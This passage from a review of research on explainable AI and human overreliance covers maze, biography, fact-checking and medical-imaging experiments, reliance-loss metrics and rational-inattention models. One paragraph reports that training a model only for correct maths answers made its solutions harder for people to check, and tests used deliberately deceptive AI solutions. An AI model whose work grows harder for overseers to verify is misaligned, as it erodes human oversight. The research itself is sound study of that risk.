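The experiment on fake hotel reviews counts as a failure by this standard, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate that highlighted words raised people's accuracy there by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights cannot help anyone check an answer, so people probably gained much of this accuracy by accepting more answers from an AI that was usually right.

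Feature attributions may help more with images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists identified lung lesions more precisely with an explainable AI than with one that gave no explanation. A mark on an image can show people where to look, so it is more like the highlighted birthplace than the highlighted praise in a film review.

### Giving people the evidence

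Outside mazes, the nearest equivalent to a highlighted path is often a passage from a reliable source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read wrong explanations from ChatGPT judged only 35% of the claims correctly. On the same kind of claims, people who read retrieved passages instead were right 54% of the time, and people who read neither were right 49% of the time.

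Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict and then either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation did not reliably change how often they used either the right or the wrong verdicts.

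The explanations made people less likely to open every document. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide without reading everything. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents themselves improved decisions.

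### Hard to search and hard to decide

In the maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance most when the task was hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 200 people to read short online biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All participants saw an AI's answer, and 97 also saw the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

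The researchers were interested in 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. They chose ones on which most volunteers in a small pilot had disagreed with the AI, so that people who gave its answer in the main study would probably be following its advice. Each participant first judged some of the 14 without help, and the researchers used these answers to score the difficulty of each biography:

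difficulty = (1 − share of people who chose the most popular answer) ÷ 0.8.

With five professions to choose from, at least 20% of people must choose the most popular answer, so the score runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers are evenly split. Scores for the 14 biographies ranged from 0.1 for the easiest, where about 92% of people chose the same profession, to 0.66 for the hardest, where about 47% did.

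Participants then judged 19 biographies with the AI, without feedback. The AI was wrong on five. Overreliance rose steeply with difficulty in both groups. On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them, but this advantage shrank as difficulty increased and then disappeared. The published odds ratios imply that on the easiest biography, the odds of accepting the AI's wrong answer were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. The two groups would be equally likely to accept a wrong answer at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree on an answer.

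This evidence is only suggestive. The effect of highlights on acceptance depended on difficulty (p = 0.039), but the same pattern in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.118). The researchers had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies and to do harm on hard ones. The statistical model also allowed for differences among participants but not for other differences among the biographies. With only 14 biographies, a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result.

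Even if the pattern is real, it does not contradict the maze experiments, because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. A hard maze takes a long search, but a person who keeps going will find the answer. A biography is hard because more than one profession fits it. It takes no longer to read than an easy one, and rereading it may not help.

| Decision | Effort to solve it alone | Effort to check the AI with the explanation | Does checking settle the answer? |
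|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | Low | Low | Yes |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | High | Low | Yes |
| Hard maze, path in words | High | High | Yes, if the person finishes |
| Easy biography, highlighted words | Low | About the same as solving it | Usually |
| Hard biography, highlighted words | Moderate | About the same as solving it | Often not |

In cost-benefit terms, a larger maze takes more effort to solve, and a highlighted path can save that effort. When a biography is more ambiguous, checking improves accuracy less, and highlighting words the reader has already seen does not change that. A harder task therefore makes an explanation more valuable only if people can check the answer without solving the task themselves.

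An explanation can be easy to verify and still save too little effort to matter, as in the Wikipedia studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues abandoned.

The results for the easy biographies are harder to explain. Unlike in the easy mazes, people accepted some of the AI's wrong answers even though the right profession was fairly obvious, but they did so less often with highlights. Zhang and colleagues think that people who already know the answer can use the highlights to recognise the AI's mistake. For example, seeing that the AI relied on one misleading word may make its answer easier to dismiss. If so, the cost-benefit account does not obviously predict the benefit, because the explanation helps people resolve a disagreement with the AI rather than saving them work.

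### Similar cases and people's own knowledge

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how 26 people decided whether to follow an AI. Half judged which of five professions a person had from a biography, and half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, thinking aloud. The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, which lowered its accuracy from more than 75% to 62.5%.

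Participants saw a feature attribution for eight of the cases. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that only the similar cases produced complementary performance. On biographies, people shown feature attributions also scored slightly higher on average than either people or the AI alone, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Both kinds of explanation helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, feature attributions made people less accurate than they had been alone, while similar cases left their accuracy about the same.

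In the recordings, people seemed to reject the AI's predictions for three reasons. Some already had a strong view of the case. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income because they knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Others disagreed with how the AI had weighed a particular fact, or saw signs that its prediction was unreliable. People with only a weak view tended to defer to the AI when they found nothing wrong with its explanation.

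Feature attributions seem to have interfered with people's own judgment. One participant said that the highlighted words made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the text. On the income task, participants who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer in eight cases after seeing a feature attribution. In five of those cases, the participant admitted to being unsure and deferred to the AI.

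The true answers shown with the similar cases gave people an extra clue. The published counts include 23 decisions for which the AI had misjudged both similar cases. The AI was wrong about the new case in all 23, and participants answered correctly in 20. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right 63% of the time on income and 60% on biographies, so participants could not have done as well overall by copying alone.

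The experiment was small and had no prediction-only condition. Participants were judging the cases for the second time, and having to think aloud may have made them more careful. Most had graduate degrees, and many considered themselves experts in machine learning. Pairs of misjudged cases would also be less common in ordinary use, where the AI makes fewer mistakes. Still, people gained from explanations that do not verify an answer in the way a maze path does. Seeing that the AI has just been wrong about two similar people is a reason to trust it less about this person's income, even though their incomes do not prove what this person earns.

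### Judging verifiability in advance

This result raises a problem for Fok and Weld's claim. They describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a serious fault in the model. But if every clue that helps people catch a mistake counts as verification, the claim becomes true by definition.

Fok and Weld's sorting of the earlier experiments has a related weakness, because they already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they gave no scoring rule that others could apply. For instance, studies by Parrish and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues both used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld judged that the written arguments in the first study did not allow verification but that the interactive AI in the second did. Being able to question the AI may well make its answers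 easier to check, but it could also make the AI more persuasive. Fok and Weld themselves note that interactive explanations take more effort and can reinforce biases. Two careful readers who did not know the results might have classified these studies differently.

One remedy is to have people who do not know the results rate each task and explanation. Fok and Weld cite suitable criteria from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of a right answer. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem. The other members must know enough to recognise a right answer, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Raters could apply most of these conditions before an experiment begins, with an AI in place of the member who has the answer.

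A more direct method is to ask people to check the answers and measure how well they do. Under the definition of checkability in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the AI must produce correct solutions that the checker accepts, and the checker must reject wrong ones, even when another AI has written them to deceive. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school maths problem. When they trained a model only to get the answers right, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, so a model can become more accurate while its work becomes harder to check.

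Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted errors in worked maths solutions and had 125 students look for them. Students correctly classified solutions as right or wrong 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram linking the steps. But nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so rejecting every solution would have scored 90%. The students also had to identify the faulty step, which is a better measure because guessing helps much less. They found it 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram.

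People can check a model's work faster without checking it more accurately. In *HoT* (2025), highlights that linked a model's reasoning to facts in the question cut checking time by nearly 25%, but they also tended to make people believe wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

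Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much an explanation could help before anyone uses it. They prove that an explanation calculated from a case and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. A maze, for example, already contains all the information needed to find the route through it. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who would not otherwise make full use of the information they have.

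Guo and colleagues estimate what an explanation could add by taking decisions that people made without it and calculating how much more accurate an ideal reasoner could be by combining those decisions with the explanation. For the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, they found that nearly every type of explanation could add almost nothing. They say this method would have predicted the disappointing result in advance, though they applied it afterwards.

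They also reject Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must allow verification, because an explanation may help by drawing attention to useful information in the case. Their own estimate can miss this benefit. For example, a highlighted path shown without the maze does not reveal whether it crosses a wall, so it seems to contain little information of its own. Their method can put an upper limit on how much people might gain from using the maze better, but it cannot determine how much easier the path makes the maze to use.

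The checking test comes closer to what the cost-benefit account requires. Before the main experiment, one group could solve the cases alone while another used the explanation to check right and wrong answers. If checking took much less time than solving and people rejected most of the wrong answers, the researchers would predict that the explanation reduces overreliance. The main experiment would then test this prediction on new people, who could accept the AI's answers without checking them. If they over-relied on the AI even though the earlier group had checked answers quickly and accurately, the explanation would be verifiable but people would not be bothering to use it.

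## Do people weigh effort and benefit well? Formal models and evidence

Someone who skips a quick, reliable check may be making a mistake, or may have reasonably decided that the answer was not worth the trouble. The cost-benefit account has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, people check more when checking gets easier or a right answer pays more. The effect of the larger bonus in the maze experiments is good evidence for this. In the stronger version, people check about as much as is worth their while. A worker who checks twice as many answers when the pay doubles fits the weaker version, but may still be checking far too few answers, or the wrong ones.

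To test the stronger claim, researchers need to know how well people could have done.

### The best score the information allows

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take their standard from statistical decision theory. They treat the final decision as a choice between two answers, the one the person would have given alone and the AI's. An ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in cases like this one, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. When decisions are simply right or wrong, the framework needs four scores:

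- R₀, the baseline, is the accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
- R, the benchmark, is the accuracy of the ideal decision-maker. It is the average, over all cases, of the larger of two probabilities: that the person's answer is right and that the AI's is, given the information shown.
- B is the accuracy that real people achieved with the AI.
- Rₘ is the best accuracy possible for someone who takes the AI's side in the same share of disagreements as real people did, but chooses those disagreements ideally.

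The difference R − R₀ is the most that a person and an AI could gain by combining their answers. Two ratios then divide up the shortfall from the benchmark:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss from siding with it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a reader and an AI each classify 100 book reviews as positive or negative. They agree on 60 and are right about 50 of those. They disagree on 20 plainly written reviews, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and on 20 sarcastic ones, where it is right only 30% of the time. The AI alone scores 50 + 16 + 6 = 72, and the reader alone scores 50 + 4 + 14 = 68. An ideal decision-maker would side with the AI on the plain reviews and with the reader on the sarcastic ones, for a score of 50 + 16 + 14 = 80.

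Now suppose the reader sides with the AI on 16 of the 20 plain reviews and 8 of the sarcastic ones, or 60% of the disagreements. The reader's average score is then 74.4. Someone who sided with the AI equally often, but chose the best cases for it, would side with it on all 20 plain reviews and only 4 sarcastic ones, and score 78.4.

| | Accuracy | Share of the possible 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|
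| Benchmark (R) | 80.0% | |
| Lost by siding with the AI too often (R − Rₘ) | 1.6 points | 20% |
| Lost by choosing the wrong cases (Rₘ − B) | 4.0 points | 50% |
| Gained over the AI alone (B − R₀) | 2.4 points | 30% |

The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in half the disagreements. Someone who sided with it in a randomly chosen half would match that rate but score only 70, less than the AI alone.

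Guo, Wu and colleagues say people over-rely when they side with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. This differs from counting the wrong AI answers people accept, because even the ideal decision-maker accepts some. In the example, the AI is wrong on four of the plain reviews where following it is the best choice.

### The law-school questions again

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this framework to the law-school questions used by Bansal and colleagues. People with AI help had done better on these questions than either people or the AI alone. The new analysis confirmed this for every condition, but it also found that people had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

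People sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall in their performance. Most of it came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions. If that is right, lowering people's general trust in the AI would have helped them little. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognise the kinds of question on which the AI tends to succeed or fail.

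The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Participants had not first answered on their own, so the analysis had to estimate those answers from how people answered each question. The main benchmark also came from the experiment's own records, and an ideal decision-maker who has studied those records can know which questions the AI got wrong, which no participant could have known. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore call this benchmark an upper bound. When they repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower and fairer benchmark, discrimination loss was still the larger of the two losses.

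They found other patterns in other experiments. In the study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them as well as the AI, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance, however good the explanations. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Having people answer first may therefore improve how often they follow the AI without helping them recognize when they should follow it.

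The framework cannot be used to judge whether people weigh effort well, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker for whom thinking takes no effort. Working through a law-school argument does take effort, and a participant who would rather lose a little accuracy than do that work 20 times is not necessarily making a mistake. The gap between R and B measures lost accuracy, some of which may have been worth giving up to save effort.

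### Why an explanation can help at all

An ideal decision-maker of this kind would have no use for most explanations, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. A program computes the explanation from the case and the prediction, so anyone who has both and can reason without limit could work it out too:

P(truth | case, prediction, explanation) = P(truth | case, prediction).

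By the same reasoning, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the information given to the model. Real people clearly fall short of this ideal. In the nutrition experiment, predictions alone made people much more accurate, even though everyone had the same photographs.

The result does not cover cases where the model has information that the person lacks. If a model uses a patient's whole history and the doctor sees only today's tests, an explanation that mentions an old diagnosis gives the doctor new information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation could help even if it adds no new information.

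A misinformed agent sees an imperfect version of the case but decides sensibly from it. For example, someone might skim a long review and miss the sentence that reverses its verdict. Mathematically, the case is randomly scrambled before it reaches the agent. Scrambling can destroy information but never add any, so on average the agent cannot do better than someone who saw the original. An explanation helps if the agent can learn about the answer from it with less effort than from the case itself, as with a highlighted path through a maze.

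A misoptimising agent knows the odds but does not reliably act on them, perhaps for lack of time. The model represents this with a softmax rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

P(choosing an option) = e^(value of that option) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all options.

Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, the other has a 30% chance, and a right answer is worth 1. The agent picks the better answer only about 60% of the time, and so is right about 54% of the time instead of 70%. An explanation can help the agent judge how likely the AI is to be right. In the model, an agent who puts that probability at q takes the AI's answer with probability q and otherwise makes their own unreliable choice. If the AI recommends the better answer and the agent correctly sets q at 70%, accuracy rises to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 54%, or about 65%.

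Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest that people might estimate q by comparing the highlighted features with the ones they would have used themselves. An agent who raises q after seeing reasonable highlights beside a wrong answer will accept more errors, so the model allows for explanations that do harm.

Both agents need some prior knowledge. An agent who knows neither how the facts of a case relate to the truth nor how reliable the AI is has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. Such an agent would need direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right.

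Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the limits of both agents to the effort that thinking takes, but the blur and the noise are fixed, so neither agent chooses how hard to think. People in the maze experiments responded to a bonus, whereas a bonus would not lead the misinformed agent to read more carefully. To represent that response, a model has to let people decide how much to investigate.

### Choosing how much to investigate

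Economists have such a model, called rational inattention, which grew out of work by Christopher Sims. A person can learn as much as they like about the options before deciding, but pays for it in mental effort. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes it, the person maximises

expected payoff − cost of the reduction in uncertainty,

and measures uncertainty by entropy. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of two bits and two equally likely answers have one, so narrowing four to two costs one bit's worth of effort. It can be rational to check a few of the possible answers and ignore the rest. An AI that supplies a short list of plausible answers does some of the narrowing for free, and the person can spend the effort on choosing among those that remain. The same reasoning can favour simpler advice. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence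 Algorithms* (2026), a less informative prediction can serve people better than a more informative one if it takes less attention to use.

When people choose how much to investigate, good advice can lead them to investigate less. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, a right answer pays 50 cents, and solving the problem takes effort worth 7 cents. Guessing is worth 25 cents on average and solving is worth 43, so a sensible person solves it and is always right. Now suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time offers its answer. Accepting it unchecked is worth 45 cents on average, and solving is still worth 43, so the same person accepts it and is right only 90% of the time. Although this person weighs effort and benefit perfectly, they accept every wrong answer the AI gives, which is the highest possible rate of overreliance.

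Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this effect in a rational-inattention model. The person receives the AI's advice without effort, decides how much more to investigate, and then acts. They distinguish the value of the final decision from the person's net value, which subtracts the effort of investigating. The person maximises net value, but an employer or a patient may care only about how good the decision is.

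The paper's main example is a choice of whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30% of patients who are low-risk, 3 for the 10% who are severe cases, and −3 for the other 60%, whom it harms. Not treating is always worth 0. The AI identifies every severe case but does not distinguish low-risk patients from those whom treatment would harm. The percentages of patients treated, given below, come from the calculations in the paper's appendix.

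| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients treated | 44% | 0% |
| Patients treated who should not be | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe cases treated | 86% | 100% |
| Value of the decisions | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without AI, the value of the decisions is

0.3 × 0.44 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.014 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0.86 × 3 ≈ 0.36.

Without the AI, the doctor investigates mainly because missing a severe case would be harmful, and finds many of the low-risk patients in the process. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, the benefit of finding low-risk patients is too small to justify investigating, so the doctor treats every severe case and nobody else. The decisions are worth about 18% less than without the AI, although the AI makes no mistakes and the doctor is better off after counting the effort saved.

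### When advice cannot do this

However, Chen, Lin and Huang prove that in the same model, advice never lowers the average value of decisions when there are only two possible truths, such as pass or fail. In that case, people investigate until they reach fixed levels of confidence, for instance 95% sure either way, regardless of how sure they were at the start. If advice leaves them short of those levels, they keep investigating until they reach them, and if it takes them further, they end up surer than they would have been without it.

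Advice lowered accuracy on the 50-cent question, even though it has two possible answers, because solving it takes the same effort however sure the person already is. With an entropy cost, someone who is already 90% sure needs less effort to become certain than someone who has no idea. Many real checks are like the 50-cent question, since following a highlighted path to the exit takes as long with a good AI as with a bad one. The reassuring proof may therefore not apply to the tasks in which researchers have tested explanations.

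Where its assumptions do hold, the proof helps to identify mistakes. The first of the two car-price experiments had only two possible answers, yet the advice made decisions worse on balance. The decision-maker in the model knows how reliable the advice is, but the participants received no feedback, so they probably did not realise that half the AI's answers were wrong. A mistaken belief about the AI explains the harm more naturally than a sensible decision to save effort.

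Chen, Lin and Huang also find that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. In one numerical example, decisions are worth 3.71 without AI and 3.47 when the AI's advice takes no effort to interpret. If interpreting the advice takes enough effort, the person ignores it and investigates alone, and decisions are again worth 3.71. Making advice easier to absorb can therefore have the opposite effect from making it easier to check, as the highlighted path in a maze does.

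If some advice lowers the value of decisions, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Decisions can get worse because partly informative advice may lead people to stop investigating without replacing what they would have found. If the cost of investigating is based on entropy, advice never lowers the person's net value, which is the value of the decisions minus that cost. With another standard measure of uncertainty, advice can lower both the value of the decisions and the net value, because the same investigation may cost more after the advice than before it.

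Chen, Lin and Huang derived these results mathematically and did not test them on people. They recommend that anyone evaluating an AI adviser track follow-up tests, searches and record reviews as well as final decisions. Most of the experiments on explanations recorded only the decisions, so we cannot tell whether someone sensibly stopped checking or never considered checking.

### Misjudging what AI saves

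All these calculations assume that people know roughly how much effort each option will take. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this assumption in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. They used 24 simple tasks that each take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or summarising a short text.

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help. They used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for only 33%. The gap was wider for the easier version of each task, where actual use was 38% and stated preference was 20%. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people given that task did.

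The second study compared predicted savings in time and effort with actual ones. One group of 600 people estimated how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. Effort ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
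| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People judged their own speed well but expected the AI to be about twice as fast as it was. They judged the effort of working with AI correctly but overestimated the effort of working alone. On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Writing the prompt took much of the time, so a faster model would not have removed the delay.

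Yu and colleagues conclude that people often use AI when it is inefficient. The evidence supports this well for time on the easier tasks, but less well for effort. In the second study, people who had to use AI reported noticeably less effort than those who worked alone, and someone who dislikes mental work may gladly spend 10 extra seconds to avoid some. In the first study, AI users reported slightly more effort than non-users, but they had chosen to use it, perhaps because they found the tasks harder. The evidence that people misjudge the savings is stronger than the evidence that they would be better off without AI.

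Practice did not correct the mistake. In the third study, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks, then did two easy tasks on which AI was optional. Those who started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Inertia may explain part of this, as one participant said they were "already using the chatbot". The timer was hidden, so participants had little except their own sense of time to learn from.

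The gap between predicted and actual use calls for caution for other reasons too. The predictions and the behaviour came from separate samples, and saying how one would prefer to do a task differs from doing it with a chatbot on the screen. The researchers counted a single prompt as use, even if the person was curious or wanted to confirm an answer. They did not vary payment, and people with more at stake might have estimated more carefully. They also removed wrong and poor answers before comparing times, so those comparisons do not measure whether AI made people more accurate.

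These results support the weaker claim of the cost-benefit account and count against the stronger one. People who thought they would finish a task faster alone used AI less, and both those who used AI and those who didn't often said they wanted to save time. They seem to have weighed time and effort but estimated both poorly. However, the study is about deciding whether to ask an AI for help, and people might estimate the effort of checking an answer more accurately, especially after practice.

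If people weigh effort and benefit poorly, an explanation could make checking quick without changing their decisions, because people who expect a tedious check will not start one. Researchers would also find it harder to test the cost-benefit account by measuring how long checking actually takes, as the experiments on verifiable explanations would suggest. They would need to ask people beforehand how long they expect a check to take and how often they expect the AI to be wrong.

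## Doctors using image classifiers with explanations

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were online workers, who lost a few cents at most by accepting a wrong answer. Doctors have years of training, which should help them recognise a bad explanation. Their mistakes can harm patients, so checking should be more worthwhile for them. Explanations might therefore help doctors even where they did little for online workers.

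### Two studies of skin-lesion diagnosis

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and an early melanoma can look much like a nevus, or mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists already use. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features typical of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion. The explanation names the features and outlines them in the image.

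The researchers tested it on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each diagnosed the same 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with an explanation in the third. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were repeated.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a similar study with an improved classifier and 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 lesions. The researchers left out the unaided round and tracked the doctors' eye movements.

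The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles diagnosed correctly.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, on its test images | 81% | 86.5% |
| Doctors alone | 66.2% | not tested |
| Doctors with the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Doctors with diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| P-value for adding the explanation | 0.34 | 0.013 |

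The results conflict less than the P-values suggest, because both studies have wide margins of error. A true gain of about two percentage points would be consistent with both.

Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why explanations might have helped more in 2025 than in 2024. The classifier was more accurate, and doctors saw only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas in 2024 they saw every feature it had detected. The 2024 participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. A single explanation takes less effort to check than several, so the larger benefit in 2025 fits the cost-benefit account, but too much changed between the studies to identify the cause.

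A more serious problem is that every doctor in both studies saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation before seeing it with one. Any improvement from practice, or from having seen the lesions before, would look like a benefit of explanations, while growing boredom would hide a real benefit. The round with explanations was the doctors' second look at the lesions in the 2025 study and their third in the 2024 study. If people improve mostly between the first look and the second, practice alone could produce a gain in the 2025 study and almost none in the 2024 study. Practice could also account for part of the six-point gain after doctors saw the AI's diagnosis in the 2024 study.

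Chanda and colleagues argue that the doctors probably remembered little, because studies have found that radiologists are poor at recognising scans they have seen before. But people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. The researchers also acknowledge that the doctors may have been more diligent in one round than in the other. They could have controlled for this by giving half the doctors the explanations first, or by using separate groups.

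The problem is worse in very small studies. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read scans without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%, but people usually read a scan faster the second time.

### More agreement or better judgment?

In the 2024 study, explanations raised doctors' overall agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5% (P = 0.009). Doctors agreed with 63% of its wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them, although this rise could be due to chance. The AI was right on 81% of the images, so agreement with its right diagnoses must have risen from about 80% to 82%. The doctors therefore became no better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust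 in the AI's diagnoses rose by 18%. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's diagnoses.

The 2025 results are harder to interpret. Among the 25 doctors who wore an eye-tracking device, the published counts imply that agreement with the AI rose from 342 to 355 of 400 diagnoses, or 3.25 percentage points. If these doctors had only become more willing to accept the AI's diagnoses, right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by about 3.25 × (2 × 0.865 − 1) = 2.4 points. It rose by 2.3 points, from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

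The other 51 doctors took part online, with webcams recording their eyes. Their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% (P = 0.018), but agreement with the AI hardly changed, going from 302 to 303 of 353 diagnoses. This is weak evidence that they got better at judging the AI's diagnoses, or at diagnosing generally, because the agreement counts cover fewer than half of these doctors.

### What eye tracking showed about effort

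The 2025 study used the number of fixations, brief pauses of the eyes on one point, as a sign of mental effort. The averages per image were as follows.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Doctor disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Doctors looked longer at the lesions on which they disagreed with the AI. We would expect this if rejecting advice takes more effort than accepting it, but difficult lesions may also cause both disagreement and longer inspection.

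Explanations increased the number of fixations, even though the doctors had seen the lesions before. If explanations had saved them much visual work, the number should have fallen. But the explanations also added more to look at, and fixation counts don't distinguish reading an explanation from examining a lesion. The increase was only two or three fixations, which took less than a second in total at an average of about 0.3 seconds each, so either the explanations were very quick to check or many doctors barely checked them.

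Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis in a hospital simulation room. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could revise their doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

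Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was were also unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

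These doctors seem to have noticed that the advice was wrong without an explanation. They may have compared the dose with their own first choice, which is a quick check for an expert. An explanation adds little in that case and would be more useful for mistakes that do not look wrong.

### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied that kind of mistake in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read up to nine case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

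The participants diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. A reasonably accurate model gave the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever a patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Because different people saw the predictions with and without heatmaps, this study avoids the main weakness of the dermatology studies. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

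| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

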